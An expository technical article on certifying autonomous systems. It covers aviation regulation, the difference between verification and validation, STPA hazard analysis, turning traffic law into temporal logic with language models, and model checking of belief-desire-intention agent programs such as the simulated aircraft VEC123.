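# Certifying the safety of autonomous systems: verified agent programs and whole-system safety

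## What certification means and how an autonomous system is built

An autonomous system is a machine or piece of software that makes its own decisions and carries them out without a person supervising each one. Driverless cars, space probes, inspection robots in nuclear waste stores and unmanned aircraft are all autonomous to some degree. Where such a machine could hurt people, an independent body may have to certify it, which means determining that it complies with the regulations for its kind. Aviation has certified crewed aircraft for about a century. The manufacturer produces evidence about the airframe and its equipment but not about the pilot, who is assumed to be qualified. Once a program takes over some of the pilot's decisions, somebody has to produce evidence about the program as well.

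That evidence can include a mathematical proof. Engineers can write the decision-making program so that they can prove its choices always follow the rules of the air, the traffic rules that bind human pilots. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues carried out such a proof for three rules, but regarded it as one piece of evidence, well short of what a certificate needs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of specialists, describes the wider problem of assuring autonomous systems as unresolved. How much the proof contributes depends on what the certifying body wants to know and where the program fits in the aircraft's design.

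### Regulations, standards and certificates

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between regulations, certification and standards. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets to ensure safe design and operation. In certification, an independent body determines whether a system complies with them. A standard is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that gives guidance on how to prove compliance. In civil aviation, for example, the standard DO-178C lists objectives for producing airborne software, and meeting them is the main way to get the software approved. The authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, then issues a type certificate once it is satisfied that a new type of aircraft meets the regulations.

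Certification is a legal judgement more than a scientific one. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes it as a negotiation in which the applicant tries to convince an authority that it has explored the relevant safety requirements and dealt with them properly. A proof about a program is evidence in that negotiation, but it may not correspond to any of the authority's requirements, because most existing standards, as Fisher and colleagues found, contain little or nothing about autonomy. The standards also assume human abilities. For example, no requirement obliges a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft still has both wings, because any pilot would notice the loss of one, but a program would notice only if someone had written that check.

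In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote that manufacturers wanted settled regulations before they invested in autonomous civil aircraft, but regulators were reluctant to write them while no such aircraft were in routine use. British guidance at the time offered only broad aims: an unmanned aircraft should be at least as safe as a manned one, behave equivalently, and be transparent to other airspace users.

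Some of the missing rules now exist, at least for aircraft with a pilot on the ground. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, has adopted international standards that require operators of remotely piloted aircraft to hold a certificate, much as airlines do. The standards apply from 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. Remote pilots also need licences, and the aircraft must meet airworthiness requirements, so "certified" can refer to the machine, the person or the company.

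### Verification and validation, safety and reliability

Verification checks that a system or component meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification, and the system that follows it, meet the real need. For example, when two aircraft meet head-on, each must "alter its course to the right". Webster, Fisher and colleagues verified that their program did so whenever it registered an approaching object. But if the other aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left, turning right would take both aircraft to the same side, so a sensible human pilot would break the rule and go left. A program that always turns right therefore passes verification but fails validation. The researchers added plans that accounted for the other aircraft's apparent intention, and then had to rewrite the property they were proving because the improved program no longer satisfied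 it.

Safety and reliability are likewise different properties, and a system can have one without the other. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have worked reliably but an accident has still happened. Operators who avert an accident by departing from their written procedure have been safe but unreliable.

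Her larger example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and killed 193 people. The people in charge of vessel design, harbour design, cargo and scheduling had each made decisions that were reasonable given what they knew, but they did not know how those decisions would combine. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a system, not of its components. If she is right, an agent program can be correct or reliable, but calling it safe means little without knowing the aircraft it is part of.

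The word "reliable" has different meanings in the two literatures. Fisher and colleagues use it more broadly, for software that makes good decisions in all situations, and they count driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash as a good decision. By Leveson's definition, a car instructed to keep to its own side would be unreliable but safe while it did this. Her narrower definition has the advantage of separating reliability from safety.

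### Levels and scope of autonomy

A system's level of autonomy describes how closely a person must supervise it. Fisher and colleagues distinguish seven levels, roughly following the six-grade scale that the engineering body SAE International publishes for road vehicles.

| Level | The human operator's part |
|---|---|
| None | Does everything |
| Low | Leaves simple tasks entirely to the system, with nobody standing by |
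| Assistance | Keeps some of the control, or stands ready to take it back at any time |
| Partial | Watches throughout, ready to intervene immediately |
| Conditional | May look away during specified tasks, but must step in on request |
| High | May leave the system alone in certain circumstances, for example within a set area |
| Full | Has no part at any time |

The "low" level, which the SAE scale lacks, seems slightly out of place. The operator has less to do there than at the next three levels, and the level ranks below them only because its tasks are simple.

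A system's scope is the range of things it does for itself, which is separate from how much supervision it needs. A robot vacuum cleaner that crosses a room and avoids the furniture has less scope than one that also schedules its cleaning around the household's day, though neither needs supervision. Designers often trade scope against independence, because a system with few functions can perform all of them alone, while each added function may still need a person.

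An applicant for certification has to state both the scope and the level. "The aircraft avoids other traffic by itself" gives part of the scope but not the level. The level is partial if a pilot on the ground must watch the whole flight and conditional if the pilot may attend to something else until an alarm sounds, even though the equipment on board could be identical.

### Sensors, agent, planner and controller

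Many autonomous systems are built in layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, which includes sensors, engines and actuators. The middle layer is continuous control, such as an autopilot that keeps correcting the aircraft's course. The top layer is the agent program, which makes the occasional large choices about where to go, when to divert and what to do about a fault. Once the agent program has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there, and the agent has little to do until something changes. Fisher, Dennis and Webster match a method of analysis to each layer, with tests in the real environment for the hardware, mathematics and simulation for the control software, and formal proof for the agent's choices.

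Older designs often put decisions and control into a single hybrid automaton, a model with a set of discrete states, each with its own equations of motion. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argue in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018) that such designs become hard to understand, reuse and verify as the decisions grow more complicated, and that they make it difficult to explain why the system acted as it did. A separate agent program works with much coarser information, rarely needing an exact sensor reading, only an alert that some value has crossed a threshold. This keeps its choices few enough for model checking, an automatic search through every possible execution. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) compares verifying the agent program to checking that a human pilot obeys the rules of the air.

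Systems built this way can include components that learn from data. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, confine these components to narrow jobs such as classifying camera images and leave the executive decisions to an agent with explicit rules. This is a compromise. Farrell and colleagues note that explicit rules are usually easier to inspect and verify, while learned components usually scale better. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, proposes a general agent design that combines explicit rules and learned components around a long-term memory.

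The example aircraft for what follows is VEC123, which Webster, Cameron and colleagues built as a virtual prototype and flew in simulated civil airspace. Its agent program, the Executive, polls a set of subsystems one after another, so that they cannot swamp it with messages. The subsystems cover air traffic control, fuel, navigation, weather and airspace notices, and the state of the vehicle. For avoiding other aircraft, five parts matter, and an encounter brings them in roughly in this order:

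1. The detect-and-avoid sensor picks up an "intruder", a nearby aircraft that poses a hazard.
2. The Executive receives this report when it next polls the sensor, and switches the flight into a phase called "emergency avoid".
3. The route planner calculates a path that goes to the right and around the intruder.
4. The flight control system converts the path into commands for the engine and control surfaces.
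5. The remote pilot, who set the goals of the flight, can override the system and take control at any point.

ICAO's *Frequently Used Terms* defines "detect and avoid" as the capability to sense conflicting traffic or other hazards and take the appropriate action. Despite its name, VEC123's detect-and-avoid sensor only detects hazards. The Executive, the planner and the flight control system work together to avoid them. The override works only while there is a working data connection between the aircraft and the remote pilot's station, which ICAO calls the C2 link.

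Fisher and colleagues divide decisions differently, by whether reactions, rules or principles govern them. Reactions are the tight feedback loops of an autopilot. Rules, including the rules of the air, cover normal operation. Principles apply in situations that the rules don't cover, or in which following the rules would be dangerous. Pilots call the ability to apply principles airmanship, and the left turn away from a left-turning aircraft is a small example.

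### Beliefs, goals, intentions and plans

The Executive is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are the information it stores about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires, which programmers usually call goals, are what it has to bring about, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Webster, Cameron and colleagues stress that these words are metaphors. A belief is a database entry, such as "altitude(1000)".

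The programmer supplies the plans. Each has a triggering event, a guard (conditions that must hold, typically about beliefs and goals) and a list of deeds. The agent that Webster, Fisher and colleagues wrote for their earlier study had 44 plans, and the one for a head-on encounter amounts to this in plain words:

> When the agent acquires the goal of dealing with an approaching object, and believes that it is in normal flight and has a current direction, it deletes the belief that flight is normal and replaces the current direction with "right". It then records that emergency avoidance is under way and that an object is approaching, and adopts the goal of polling the other components again.

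The agent replaces the direction in one indivisible step, so it is never without a direction. If the database held different beliefs, the guard would fail and this plan would not run.

Agent programs appeal to certifying bodies because the reasons for a decision can be inspected. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that exceeds the speed limit. It may have a false belief about the limit, or it may have a correct belief and a plan that permits speeding to avoid an accident. Someone watching the car could not tell which. A false belief calls for better information, while a plan that permits speeding raises the question of whether the car should have that plan.

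### Three logical symbols

To prove anything about such a program, engineers must first translate the rules into logic. The British rules of the air contain about 15,000 words, many of them ambiguous, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) calls it impractical to formalise them all. Existing translations add three symbols to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (⇒).

- □ means "always". □¬collision reads: from now on, there is never a collision.
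- ◇ means "eventually". ◇landed reads: at some moment, now or in the future, the aircraft has landed. The symbol sets no deadline.
- B means "the agent believes". B intruderAircraft reads: the agent believes that there is an intruder on a collision course.

Webster, Cameron and colleagues combined all three to express the rule about head-on encounters:

□(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇ B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

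The formula means that, at every moment, if the Executive believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it has entered the emergency-avoid phase. Both halves of the formula refer to entries in the Executive's database. The formula doesn't mention turning right, which is the point of the rule for a human pilot, because the planner works out the turn.

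## Finding hazards and writing requirements that can be checked

Engineers didn't have to write the rule about head-on encounters, because human pilots already follow it. But no rulebook covers most of what an unmanned aircraft must and must not do, so engineers have to work that out before they can prove anything about its program. They usually start from hazards, which are states of the system that lead to harm in some surroundings, such as flying too close to another aircraft. For each hazard, they write requirements that keep the system out of that state.

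### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The older methods of finding hazards start from component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. A fault tree starts with an accident, such as a mid-air collision, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, joined by "and" or "or". If the failures are independent, engineers can calculate how likely the accident is. For example, two sensors that each fail once in 10,000 flight hours would both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours.

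In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) accept that this approach worked well enough for electromechanical machines, but argue that it suits software badly because software doesn't fail at random. Even for hardware, the figures can be far off. The manufacturer of one airliner's lithium-ion batteries expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

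Their main objection is that accidents also happen when every part works as required. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors in the legs. Unfolding the legs also triggered those sensors. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software was already running when the legs unfolded because its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though a proof that it met its requirements would have succeeded.

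Aircraft have crashed in similar ways. Reversing thrust in the air is dangerous, so designers lock an airliner's thrust reversers until sensors detect that it has landed. When a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate. The pilots expected reverse thrust and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards into an embankment. Thomas (2020), in *STPA intro*, describes a Learjet 60 that crashed in South Carolina in 2008 after a burst tyre damaged its landing gear sensors. The computer treated the aircraft as airborne, so it did not carry out the pilots' commands for reverse thrust and increased forward thrust instead. Although the sensors were damaged, the control system worked as its designers intended.

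Fault trees and FMEA prompt the analyst to ask what might break, but anticipating these accidents required a different question. An analyst could still have added "leg sensors give a false signal" to a fault tree for the lander, and one older method, the hazard and operability study, looks for deviations from intended operation rather than failures.

### STPA applied to the command "avoid"

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), Leveson's alternative, starts from commands and identifies when each one would be dangerous. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe commands, and work out how each could come about.

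For VEC123, the simulated unmanned aircraft, the losses are deaths, injuries and damaged aircraft. The first hazard to consider is VEC123 coming closer to another aircraft than the minimum separation. The control structure is a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. For VEC123, it shows commands passing from the remote pilot down to the flight control system, and the sensor's reports returning to the Executive.

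In the third step, the analyst considers four ways a command could be unsafe. Here "avoid" means that the Executive switches into the emergency-avoid phase, which starts the planner.

| The command is | Unsafe case | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An intruder is on a collision course and the Executive stays in normal flight | Whenever an intruder is on a collision course, the Executive commands "avoid" |
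| Given wrongly | There is no intruder, or the turn leads towards a hill or a third aircraft | The Executive commands "avoid" only when there is an intruder, and only along a path that keeps the minimum distance from everything else |
| Given too late | Too little time remains to complete the turn | The Executive commands "avoid" within a fixed time of the first detection |
| Stopped too soon | The aircraft returns to its course while the intruder is still converging | The aircraft stays in the avoid phase until the intruder has passed and the distance is growing |

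Webster and colleagues' formula for head-on encounters covers only part of the first row. It starts from what the Executive believes about an intruder, so it doesn't cover an intruder that the sensor missed. It also sets no deadline.

The deadline has to come from the physics of the encounter. Suppose the sensor detects intruders at 3 kilometres and both aircraft fly at 50 metres per second. They close at 100 metres per second, which leaves 30 seconds. If the planner takes 2 seconds and the turn takes 15 to create enough separation, the Executive must react within 13 seconds. Since it polls its subsystems one after another, a full round could take longer than that, and VEC123 would then break the requirement even though no part had failed.

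Analysts can search for unsafe cases systematically. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* splits each case into the controller, the command, whether the controller gave it, and the context, and then goes through the combinations of context values. For a train's "open doors" command, the context is whether the train is moving and whether it is at a platform. For an aircraft's "avoid" command, the context might be whether the intruder is turning left, right or neither, whether the space to the right is clear, and whether the pilot's data link works. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 contexts. In four of them the intruder turns left, as it did when the program that always turned right failed. The analysis covers that case only because someone included the intruder's turn in the context.

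The fourth step looks for causes. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) examines each part of the control loop and lists causes including a controller's incorrect model of what it controls, late or missing feedback, conflicting commands from two controllers, failed components and changes over time. In VEC123, the incorrect model would be a false belief, and commands could conflict if the remote pilot took over and turned left while the planner was turning right. Many of the resulting requirements apply to the sensor or the handover procedure rather than the agent program.

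Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. This result deserves some caution, because they developed and teach the method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. The accidents are better evidence because they show that the causes STPA looks for are real, although they don't show how often an analyst would find those causes in advance.

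### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses the same gap for road vehicles. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a working camera may fail to detect a white lorry against a bright sky. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or by narrowing the operating domain, the conditions in which the vehicle may drive. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests, and treat those they find the same way. They must also argue that the risk from hazardous scenarios they haven't found is acceptably low.

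The standard is for cars, but the left-turning intruder shows how its groups work. The scenario was unknown and hazardous for the aircraft until Webster and colleagues thought of it, when it became known and hazardous. Once they had added plans for it, they could hope to count it as known and not hazardous.

Fisher and colleagues point out that certification often rests on three assumptions: a system has finitely many hazards, engineers can identify them all beforehand, and the hazards stay the same throughout the system's life. Some of these assumptions hold better than others.

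Finiteness causes the least trouble. Two aircraft can approach each other in infinitely many ways, but engineers can group these into a manageable number, as in the 12 contexts for "avoid". However, a group may combine cases that differ in important ways, such as a gentle left turn and a steep one.

The accident record contradicts the second assumption, that engineers can know every hazard in advance. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars could not drive off the ferries in Washington state because the ferries' motion had triggered the rental company's anti-theft devices, which disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. In the Mars Polar Lander case, people did know about the false signals, but the assumption is useful only if the people who write the requirements know about the hazard.

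The third assumption fails for any system that keeps learning in operation, because it can acquire behaviour that nobody has analysed. It can also fail for a program that never changes, as it did with the ferries, where somebody else's equipment introduced the hazard. Laws change too, and *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a vehicle has to switch to a revised rule on the date it takes effect.

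### What each layer of decisions requires

Fisher and colleagues divide decisions into reactions, rules and principles, partly to deal with unforeseen situations. *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021) matches each of these layers with the specification it needs and a description of its surroundings.

- Reactions need a mathematical envelope of operation and a continuous model of the environment. For VEC123 this could be a maximum bank angle that the autopilot must respect in winds up to a given strength.
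- Rules need logical statements and a list of anticipated scenarios. The four requirements for "avoid" belong here.
- Principles need general priorities, and have no model of the surroundings to go with them.

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is about to crash, and the only unpopulated ground lies inside an area it may not enter. Fisher and colleagues hold that it should tell air traffic control and enter the area, since obeying the rule would bring it down among people. If it must hit either a parked car or a pile of rubbish, it should hit the rubbish. Engineers can write a ranking of these outcomes into the agent program and prove that the program always follows it.

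They cannot prove that the ranking is right, and countries differ on it. In Germany, as Fisher and colleagues understood the law in 2020, a driver may not break the speed limit even to save a life, because speeding could endanger someone else. Fisher and colleagues also raise a technical question for developers: how would the system recognise that it should set a rule aside? A program can only react to what its beliefs can express, and it may well have no belief for a situation that nobody anticipated.

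### From a pilot's licence to requirements

To find all these kinds of requirements, Fisher and colleagues suggest a four-part process that starts from the licence a human would need for the same job.

To license an autonomous program, assessors can test its physical skills, such as the fine adjustments of a landing, in simulation. They can test whether it applies its knowledge by closing part of the airspace in a simulated flight and seeing whether it changes its route. A written exam would prove little, because software can store every answer without being able to apply any of them. The tests needed depend on the operating domain, so an autopilot for use only at cruising altitude needs no landing test, although every human pilot takes one.

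Human pilots also have qualities that no examiner tests because nearly everyone has them. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, can sense that a vibration is wrong without having felt it before, and wants to survive the flight. An autonomous system may need a separate requirement or sensor to replace each of these. Assessors don't need to check it for human faults such as temper or ego.

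The third part is the law and the situations that justify breaking it. Developers have to ask which rules matter most, what is an acceptable reason to break one, and what the system must be able to measure to decide.

The last part is the interface. Cockpits suit human hands, reaction times and common sense. Fisher and colleagues mention an engine explosion that set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely, but a program would need an explicit way to connect the alerts. Designers can keep the human interface, add a second one for the software, or replace it.

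This process complements STPA because the two start from different places. Applying STPA to the command "avoid" would be unlikely to bring up seat belts, while the requirements for a pilot's licence don't cover the time it takes to poll a fuel subsystem. Both methods still rely on people to notice what they normally take for granted.

### Prohibitions and minimum service

Regulations for humans often don't prohibit things that no person would do. Fisher and colleagues therefore want regulators to write down prohibitions as well as duties. For example, an air traffic control program must never direct two aircraft into each other, and a radiotherapy machine must never deliver radiation unless hospital staff have activated it. They cite the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave patients hundreds of times the normal dose in at least six accidents between 1985 and 1987,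 some of them fatal.

If requirements only prohibit things, a system can meet them by doing nothing useful. An air traffic control program can prevent conflicts in the sky by grounding every aircraft, and VEC123 would satisfy □¬collision ("there is never a collision"), at least for collisions in flight, by staying in its hangar. Fisher and colleagues ask regulators to state how much the system must do, for instance that it must grant every take-off request within a reasonable time, apart from specified exceptions. This matters especially for systems that learn, since they might find the trivial solution on their own.

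A first attempt at a minimum service level would be:

□(takeoffRequested ⇒ ◇ airborne)

The requirement that a take-off always eventually follows a request sets no time limit. Metric temporal logic extends the logic used so far by attaching time limits to the symbols. Engineers can use it to require the aircraft to be airborne within ten minutes, and can add exceptions, such as bad weather, to the left-hand side of the formula.

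### One traffic law as a formula

Road traffic law shows how much can go missing between a rule and its formula. Section 46.2-829 of the Virginia code concerns emergency vehicles that approach with siren and lights on. Other drivers must move to the nearest edge of the road, clear of any intersection, as quickly as conditions permit. They must stop and stay there until the vehicle has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, used language models to translate it. With shorter names for its parts, their formula is:

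□((emergency ∧ ¬officer) ⇒ ◇(pulledOver ∧ ((pulledOver U released) ∨ □ pulledOver)))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and U means "until". "Emergency" means an emergency vehicle is approaching with lights and siren on, and "officer" means an officer is directing traffic. "PulledOver" means the car has stopped away from a junction, on the shoulder or in the rightmost lane. "Released" means the emergency has ended or an officer is directing traffic. The formula means that whenever an emergency vehicle approaches and no officer is directing traffic, the car eventually pulls over and stays there until released.

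Saha and colleagues present this formula as an example of their method's strengths, and it does capture the exception for officers and the duty to remain stopped. But it replaces "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" with ◇, so a car could block an ambulance for ten minutes, pull over after the ambulance had passed, and still satisfy the formula. It also replaces the "nearest edge" with the right-hand side, so a driver on a one-way street who correctly pulled over to the left would violate it.

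Human translators also run into vague words. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated German rules for dual carriageways by hand. The law allows a driver to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. They found no figure for cars, so they used the difference of 10 kilometres per hour that a court had set for trucks. For "dense traffic", which lifts the ban on passing on the right, they chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

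Esterle and colleagues then checked the formulas against recordings of real traffic. Roughly one lane change in four violated the formula for leaving enough distance to the car behind. Either many drivers break this rule or the formula is stricter than the law, and it is impossible to tell which from the recordings alone. They treat a violation rate close to 100% as a probable sign of a faulty formula. This check is useful but catches only gross errors.

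Writing rules as formulas can also reveal faults in the law. German law gives traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way, but it also requires drivers to let cars from an ending lane merge in turn. Esterle and colleagues found that the law doesn't make the second rule an exception to the first. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes to find such conflicts automatically by turning each rule into a small timed model and running several models together.

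### Automatic translation

In 2020 Fisher and colleagues wrote that running existing translation software on existing standards and expecting a clean specification was "a hopeless task". Large language models have since become the most common approach to this kind of translation, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). They translate short, clear instructions well but do less well on legal text.

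Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) ran an early test on traffic rules in *TR2MTL*, using 50 rules and their formulas in metric temporal logic. GPT-4 translated 72.9% correctly when the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and 43.8% when it did not. The researchers had already replaced some vague phrases, such as German law's requirement that drivers keep constant control of the vehicle, with more concrete ones, such as driving below the maximum speed limit. A car can obey the limit on an icy road and still be out of control, so part of the rule was lost before GPT-4 translated it.

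*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 could translate twenty rules about solid white lines, drawn from German court decisions, into the programming language Prolog. With the legal wording unchanged, a prompt that made the model describe the driving scene before writing any code got 15 right (75%). Worked examples instead got 12 right (60%), and worked examples with the rules in simplified English got 11 (55%). With only twenty rules, these gaps are too small to rank the methods firmly. Among the errors, "safe distance" became a named condition with no number attached, and "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a plain prohibition because Prolog has no built-in way to represent time.

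Saha and colleagues built NeuroSTAR to catch translation errors. It collects four candidate formulas from two language models and computes sequences of events that some candidates allow and others forbid. A language model then judges which of these sequences fit the original text, and the candidates go back for revision. NeuroSTAR scored 96.4% and 100% on two sets of short instructions from which the researchers had removed ambiguous cases.

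The Virginia driving code was much harder. Its sections average 273 words, compared with 9 for one of the standard test sets. Before revision, the four candidates agreed in meaning on only 25% of the sections, compared with 86.7% for the short instructions. NeuroSTAR eventually produced usable formulas for 106 of 108 sections, and 89 of those (83.9%) passed human review.

The reviewers looked at only one sequence of events that the formula forbids, and judged whether the law forbids it too. A formula can pass this check and still allow things that the law prohibits, such as the late stop for the ambulance. The rate of correct translations could therefore be considerably lower than 83.9%.

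The most common problem was missing vocabulary. Virginia's section on aggressive driving lists speeding, following too closely, ignoring lane markings and other behaviour. NeuroSTAR reduced it to □¬aggressiveDriving, which is faithful to the law but nearly useless to a car, because the formula doesn't define aggressive driving. The formulas often left out distances and speeds too.

A vehicle also has to identify which laws apply where it is. Jian and colleagues split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, match them to 227 types of scenario. Without extra training, the model found 96% of the correct matches, but only 19% of the matches it proposed were correct. For instance, it tended to link any mention of traffic lights to intersections. After the researchers trained a short prompt for each scenario type, the model still found 95% of the correct matches,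 and 76% of its proposals were correct.

None of these studies used the strongest models available in late 2026, which would probably score higher. A better model could correct the side of the road in the Virginia formula, but if no court has decided what "substantially higher" means for a car, someone with the authority to do so would still have to choose a number.

Someone also has to check the resulting formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that people without training in formal methods struggle to tell whether a formula means what they intended. It has the model explain which part of the text each part of the formula comes from, and discusses software that draws formulas as timelines. Saha and colleagues' reviewers judged sequences of events because comparing whole formulas with the legal text took too long. A traffic lawyer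 who cannot read temporal logic could also judge these sequences, and would probably reject one in which the car pulls over after the ambulance has gone.

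## Verifying the agent program by model checking

Once a requirement is written as a formula, engineers can check whether the agent program satisfies it. Unlike a test, which runs the program in a few chosen situations, a model checker checks every execution that a given description of the surroundings allows. It either confirms the formula or produces an execution that breaks it. Dennis and colleagues developed a way to model check belief-desire-intention agents and applied it to rescue robots, satellites and a car's cruise control. Webster and colleagues applied the same kind of checking to the Executive, the agent program of the simulated aircraft VEC123.

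### From facts to beliefs

The obvious way to write a safety requirement is □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". To prove it for an aircraft, engineers would need a model of everything that could affect the flight, including the wind, the other pilot and the wear on the engine. Dennis and colleagues check this instead:

□ B ¬bad

The property □¬bad ("nothing bad ever happens") becomes □B ¬bad ("at every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening"). In the same way, ◇good ("eventually something good happens") becomes ◇B good ("eventually the agent believes that something good has happened"). The aim is to establish that the agent never deliberately makes a choice that it believes to be unsafe.

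Dennis and colleagues check the agent's beliefs and choices mainly because they cannot prove □¬bad, the property that nothing bad ever happens, of the real world. Any proof would be about a model of the world, and the model's assumptions would lie deep in its code, where a certifying body, and perhaps even the modellers, could overlook them. The agent also has a finite number of choices to check, while the possible effects of those choices are usually infinite. Dennis and colleagues also think beliefs are the right thing to check when a program replaces a pilot, because the question is then whether it would decide as a human would, given the same instrument readings. In many such systems, engineers already trust the controls beneath the agent program.

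The proof covers the agent's decisions, not their effects in the world, so it can hold even when the agent's beliefs are false. The position of the "not" in the property also matters. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase their formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but this is weaker than the formula itself, because an agent with no information would satisfy it. AJPF, the checker they use, applies the belief operator B only to simple facts, so an engineer has to choose between "B safe" and "¬B unsafe". If the distance sensor stops reporting, a car that accelerates only when it believes this is safe will hold back, while one that accelerates unless it believes this is unsafe will speed up. The cruise control that Dennis and colleagues checked uses the first, more cautious rule.

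### The method, applied to rescue robots

In the rescue example, a robot searches for a person buried in a collapsed building, which is simplified to a three-by-three grid. The robot detects a person only when both are in the same square.

The engineers first write the agent and list all its possible inputs and outputs. The search robot's only relevant perception is whether it sees a person. Its outputs are its moves and a message to a second robot that lifts rubble.

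They then check the agent in an environment made up only of those inputs. Each time the robot requests its perceptions, the model supplies "person" or "no person" at random, without representing the person's position, and the checker explores both cases. Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. They also proved that if it never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited each of the nine squares.

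The random inputs deliberately include sequences that would never occur, such as a person flickering in and out of view, because a property that holds for every sequence also holds for the realistic ones. But if the check fails, the engineers have to work out whether the sequence that caused the failure could really happen.

To conclude that the robot will actually find the person, they add assumptions about the world, each as its own formula:

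- The robot believes that it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
- The robot believes that it has reached a square exactly when it has.
- The person stays in one square.

Together with the property about visiting all nine squares, these imply that the robot eventually finds the person, and a theorem prover confirmed this automatically. The proof fails without the assumption that the person stays put, because the person could keep moving into squares the robot has already searched. Because this assumption is stated, readers can see that the result doesn't apply to a survivor who can crawl.

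The engineers rerun the check if they later change the agent, and they revise the assumptions if they learn more about its surroundings. Hybrid automata make such updates less convenient, because a checker often has to analyse decisions and physics together.

The last step combines several agents. Dennis and colleagues checked the searcher and the lifter separately and linked them with an assumption about their messages:

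- Searcher (checked): □(Bₛ found ⇒ ◇Bₛ sent)
- Messages (assumed): □(Bₛ sent ⇒ ◇Bₗ received)
- Lifter (checked): □(Bₗ received ⇒ ◇Bₗ free)

The subscripts show whose belief it is. Chaining the formulas gives □(Bₛ found ⇒ ◇Bₗ free), which means that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free. Checking the robots separately greatly reduces the number of states to check. If each robot had 100 states, checking them together could involve 10,000 combinations, compared with 200 states for two separate checks.

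This lifter concludes that the person is free because it has moved some rubble. A more careful version keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. Because they might never report this, the researchers could prove only that this version will eventually intend to free the person, or already believe that it has. To prove the original, stronger result for this version, they had to assume that the rubble eventually clears.

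### How the checker runs a program

Many model checkers work on a separate, simplified model of a program. In their earlier aircraft study, Webster and colleagues modelled the control system in PROMELA, the input language of the checker SPIN. SPIN took milliseconds to confirm that the model followed each of three rules of the air. But if the aircraft flies with different software, somebody has to show that the model matches it.

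Program model checking avoids this by running the program itself. The agents here are written in Gwendolen, a language designed for writing verifiable agents, and a Java program interprets them. Java PathFinder, from NASA's Ames Research Center, is a special version of the virtual machine that runs Java programs. Wherever the program could continue in more than one way, PathFinder saves the current state, follows one branch, then comes back and follows the others. For example, when the program calls for a random number, PathFinder continues the program once for each possible number.

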